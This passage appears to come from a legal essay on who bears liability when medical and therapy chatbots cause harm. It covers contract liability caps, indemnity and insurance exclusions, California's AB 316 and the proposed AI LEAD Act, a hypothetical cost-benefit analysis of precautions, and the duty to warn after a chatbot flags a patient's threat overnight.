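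OpenAI's consumer terms also limit what a user can recover to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. Courts may not enforce such a limit after a serious injury. In 1963 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had given up the right to sue for negligence, because people who need a hospital can't bargain over its terms. OpenAI could respond that nobody needs ChatGPT in the same way. Even if a court enforced the limit against users, the limit wouldn't bind someone like Suzanne Adams, who never agreed to it.

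Businesses mainly shift liability between themselves through indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's losses from lawsuits. AI developers often ask business customers to cover claims arising from how they use the model. If the clinic signed such a clause, the injured patient could still sue the developer, but the developer could recover its losses from the clinic. The clinic would then bear the cost even though it couldn't have retrained the model, and the developer would have less reason to retrain it.

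A clinic that has promised to pay for everything may find that its insurance doesn't cover the bill. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, and at least one insurer has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies. A patient could therefore win against a small clinic that has no coverage. Exclusions are also useful, because an insurer that agrees to cover AI will want to know how the clinic supervises it.

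### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." Air Canada made a similar argument and lost without any such law, so AB 316 probably changes few outcomes. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the injury, couldn't have foreseen it, or were less to blame than someone else, so the developer, the clinic and the doctor can still blame one another.

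The AI LEAD Act would do more to allocate responsibility. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. That would resolve the argument now before Judge Schulman. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability.

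That approach puts most of the burden on the company that can fix the model. Its weakness is that it might not cover a deployer that leaves the product unchanged but uses it inappropriately. For example, a clinic that enrolled patients with seizures in an unmodified tapering program might fall outside the bill, and those patients would have to rely on state negligence law. Like other pending bills, the bill lapses in early January unless Congress passes it.

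### Which precautions would negligence law demand?

Negligence law doesn't require every possible precaution. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. When a precaution prevents only some of the harm, the comparison is between its burden and the harm it prevents.

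The following numbers are hypothetical. A medical chatbot handles 10 million consultations a year, and 100 of them end in serious harm costing $1 million each. The harm costs $100 million a year, or $10 per consultation on average. The table shows each precaution on its own.

| Precaution | Cost | Harms prevented | Value of harm prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes the model | $5 million | 60 | $60 million | Yes |
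| Deployer screens users | $10 million | 20 | $20 million | Yes |
| Clinicians review everything | $200 million | 70 | $70 million | No |
| Clinicians review the riskiest 5 percent | $10 million | 40 | $40 million | Yes |

Having a clinician check every answer prevents the most harm, but it costs $20 per consultation to avoid $7 of expected harm. The developer's fix costs 50 cents and avoids $6. A rule requiring clinicians to check every answer would therefore put the heaviest burden on the party that prevents the least harm per dollar.

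The answers change when the precautions are combined. Suppose the developer's fix reduces the harms from 100 to 40, and each other precaution still prevents the same percentage of the harms that remain. Screening then prevents 8 harms, worth $8 million, which is less than its $10 million cost. Reviewing the riskiest 5 percent prevents 16 harms, worth $16 million, which is still more than it costs. So whether the deployer was careless for not screening depends on what the developer did, which the deployer may not know. If a developer didn't disclose an unfixed fault, deployers would be unable to work out their own duties.

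The result also depends on the $1 million figure. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so if all 100 harms were deaths, reviewing everything would easily be worthwhile on its own. After the developer's fix, though, full review would prevent only 12 more deaths than targeted review and cost an extra $190 million. That is almost $16 million per death, so targeted review would still be slightly better.

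With the fix and targeted review in place, 24 people a year are still hurt. If everyone took the precautions the formula requires, those people can recover nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability, the developer could have to compensate them if they proved a defect. Paying them $24 million would cost $2.40 per consultation across 10 million consultations. This is a strong argument for treating medical chatbots as products, at least when a company charges for them.

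Juries rarely apply this formula, and courts mostly judge doctors by what competent doctors customarily do. If doctors normally read every AI-drafted schedule, one who read only the riskiest 5 percent could lose a malpractice case even if the formula supported that choice. The professional bodies could help by stating when targeted review is acceptable. The bar association's opinion already leaves room for targeted review by tying the amount of checking to the task.

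### A threat to a chatbot at night

The same parties have to work out who holds the duty to warn. Suppose a therapist in California has a patient use a chatbot between sessions, which a therapist in Illinois probably couldn't do. At 11:40 p.m. the patient writes that he is going to kill his brother-in-law and has bought a gun. The company's software flags the message and puts an alert on the therapist's dashboard, but the therapist is asleep and doesn't read it until 8:30 the next morning.

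| Time | Who knows | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 p.m. | No human | Nobody has a clear duty to warn |
| Overnight, if the company has staff on call | The employee who reads the alert | Probably the company, if it promised to handle emergencies |
| 8:30 a.m. | The therapist | The therapist |

By morning, the therapist clearly has a duty to protect, because the patient has made a serious threat against an identifiable person. The therapist can meet that duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the brother-in-law and the police. California separately requires a report to the police within 24 hours. If that period began when the patient wrote the message, about fifteen hours are left.

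Whether an unread alert triggers a therapist's duty to warn is uncertain. California's statute covers threats that a patient has communicated to the therapist. In 2004 a California appeals court held that a threat could count even though the patient's father had passed it on, so a threat that arrives through software could probably count too. But the therapist in that case had heard the message, so the ruling may not extend to an alert that the therapist hasn't read.

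If a therapist's duty begins only when they read the chatbot's alert, they can reduce their liability by switching off notifications. If it begins when the alert arrives, every therapist who offers such a chatbot will have to monitor alerts all night, and few will offer one. A more sensible test would be whether the therapist arranged overnight cover before giving the patient the chatbot. However, California's statute may not allow a victim to sue on that basis, because liability depends on a communicated threat.

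The company's duty depends on what it took responsibility for. No staff were watching, so it had only a flag from its software, which is weak evidence that it knew of the danger. But if it had promised the therapist that a trained person would read urgent alerts at any hour, the therapist went to bed relying on that promise. When someone takes over another person's duty to protect, courts can hold them responsible to the people that duty was meant to protect. The brother-in-law could then sue the company without showing that it had a therapist's relationship with the patient.

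The developer of the underlying model has the weakest connection to the patient. The message passed through its servers, but the developer had no dealings with him and may have agreed not to read clinical conversations. It should be held responsible if the model's output encouraged the patient or gave him instructions for the attack, but for helping to cause harm rather than for failing to warn.

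If a patient attacks someone and nobody was on call to see the threat, no human failed to pass on a threat they knew about. The victim's family would have to argue that the company was careless to sell a therapy product that could detect a threat to kill but couldn't alert anyone.
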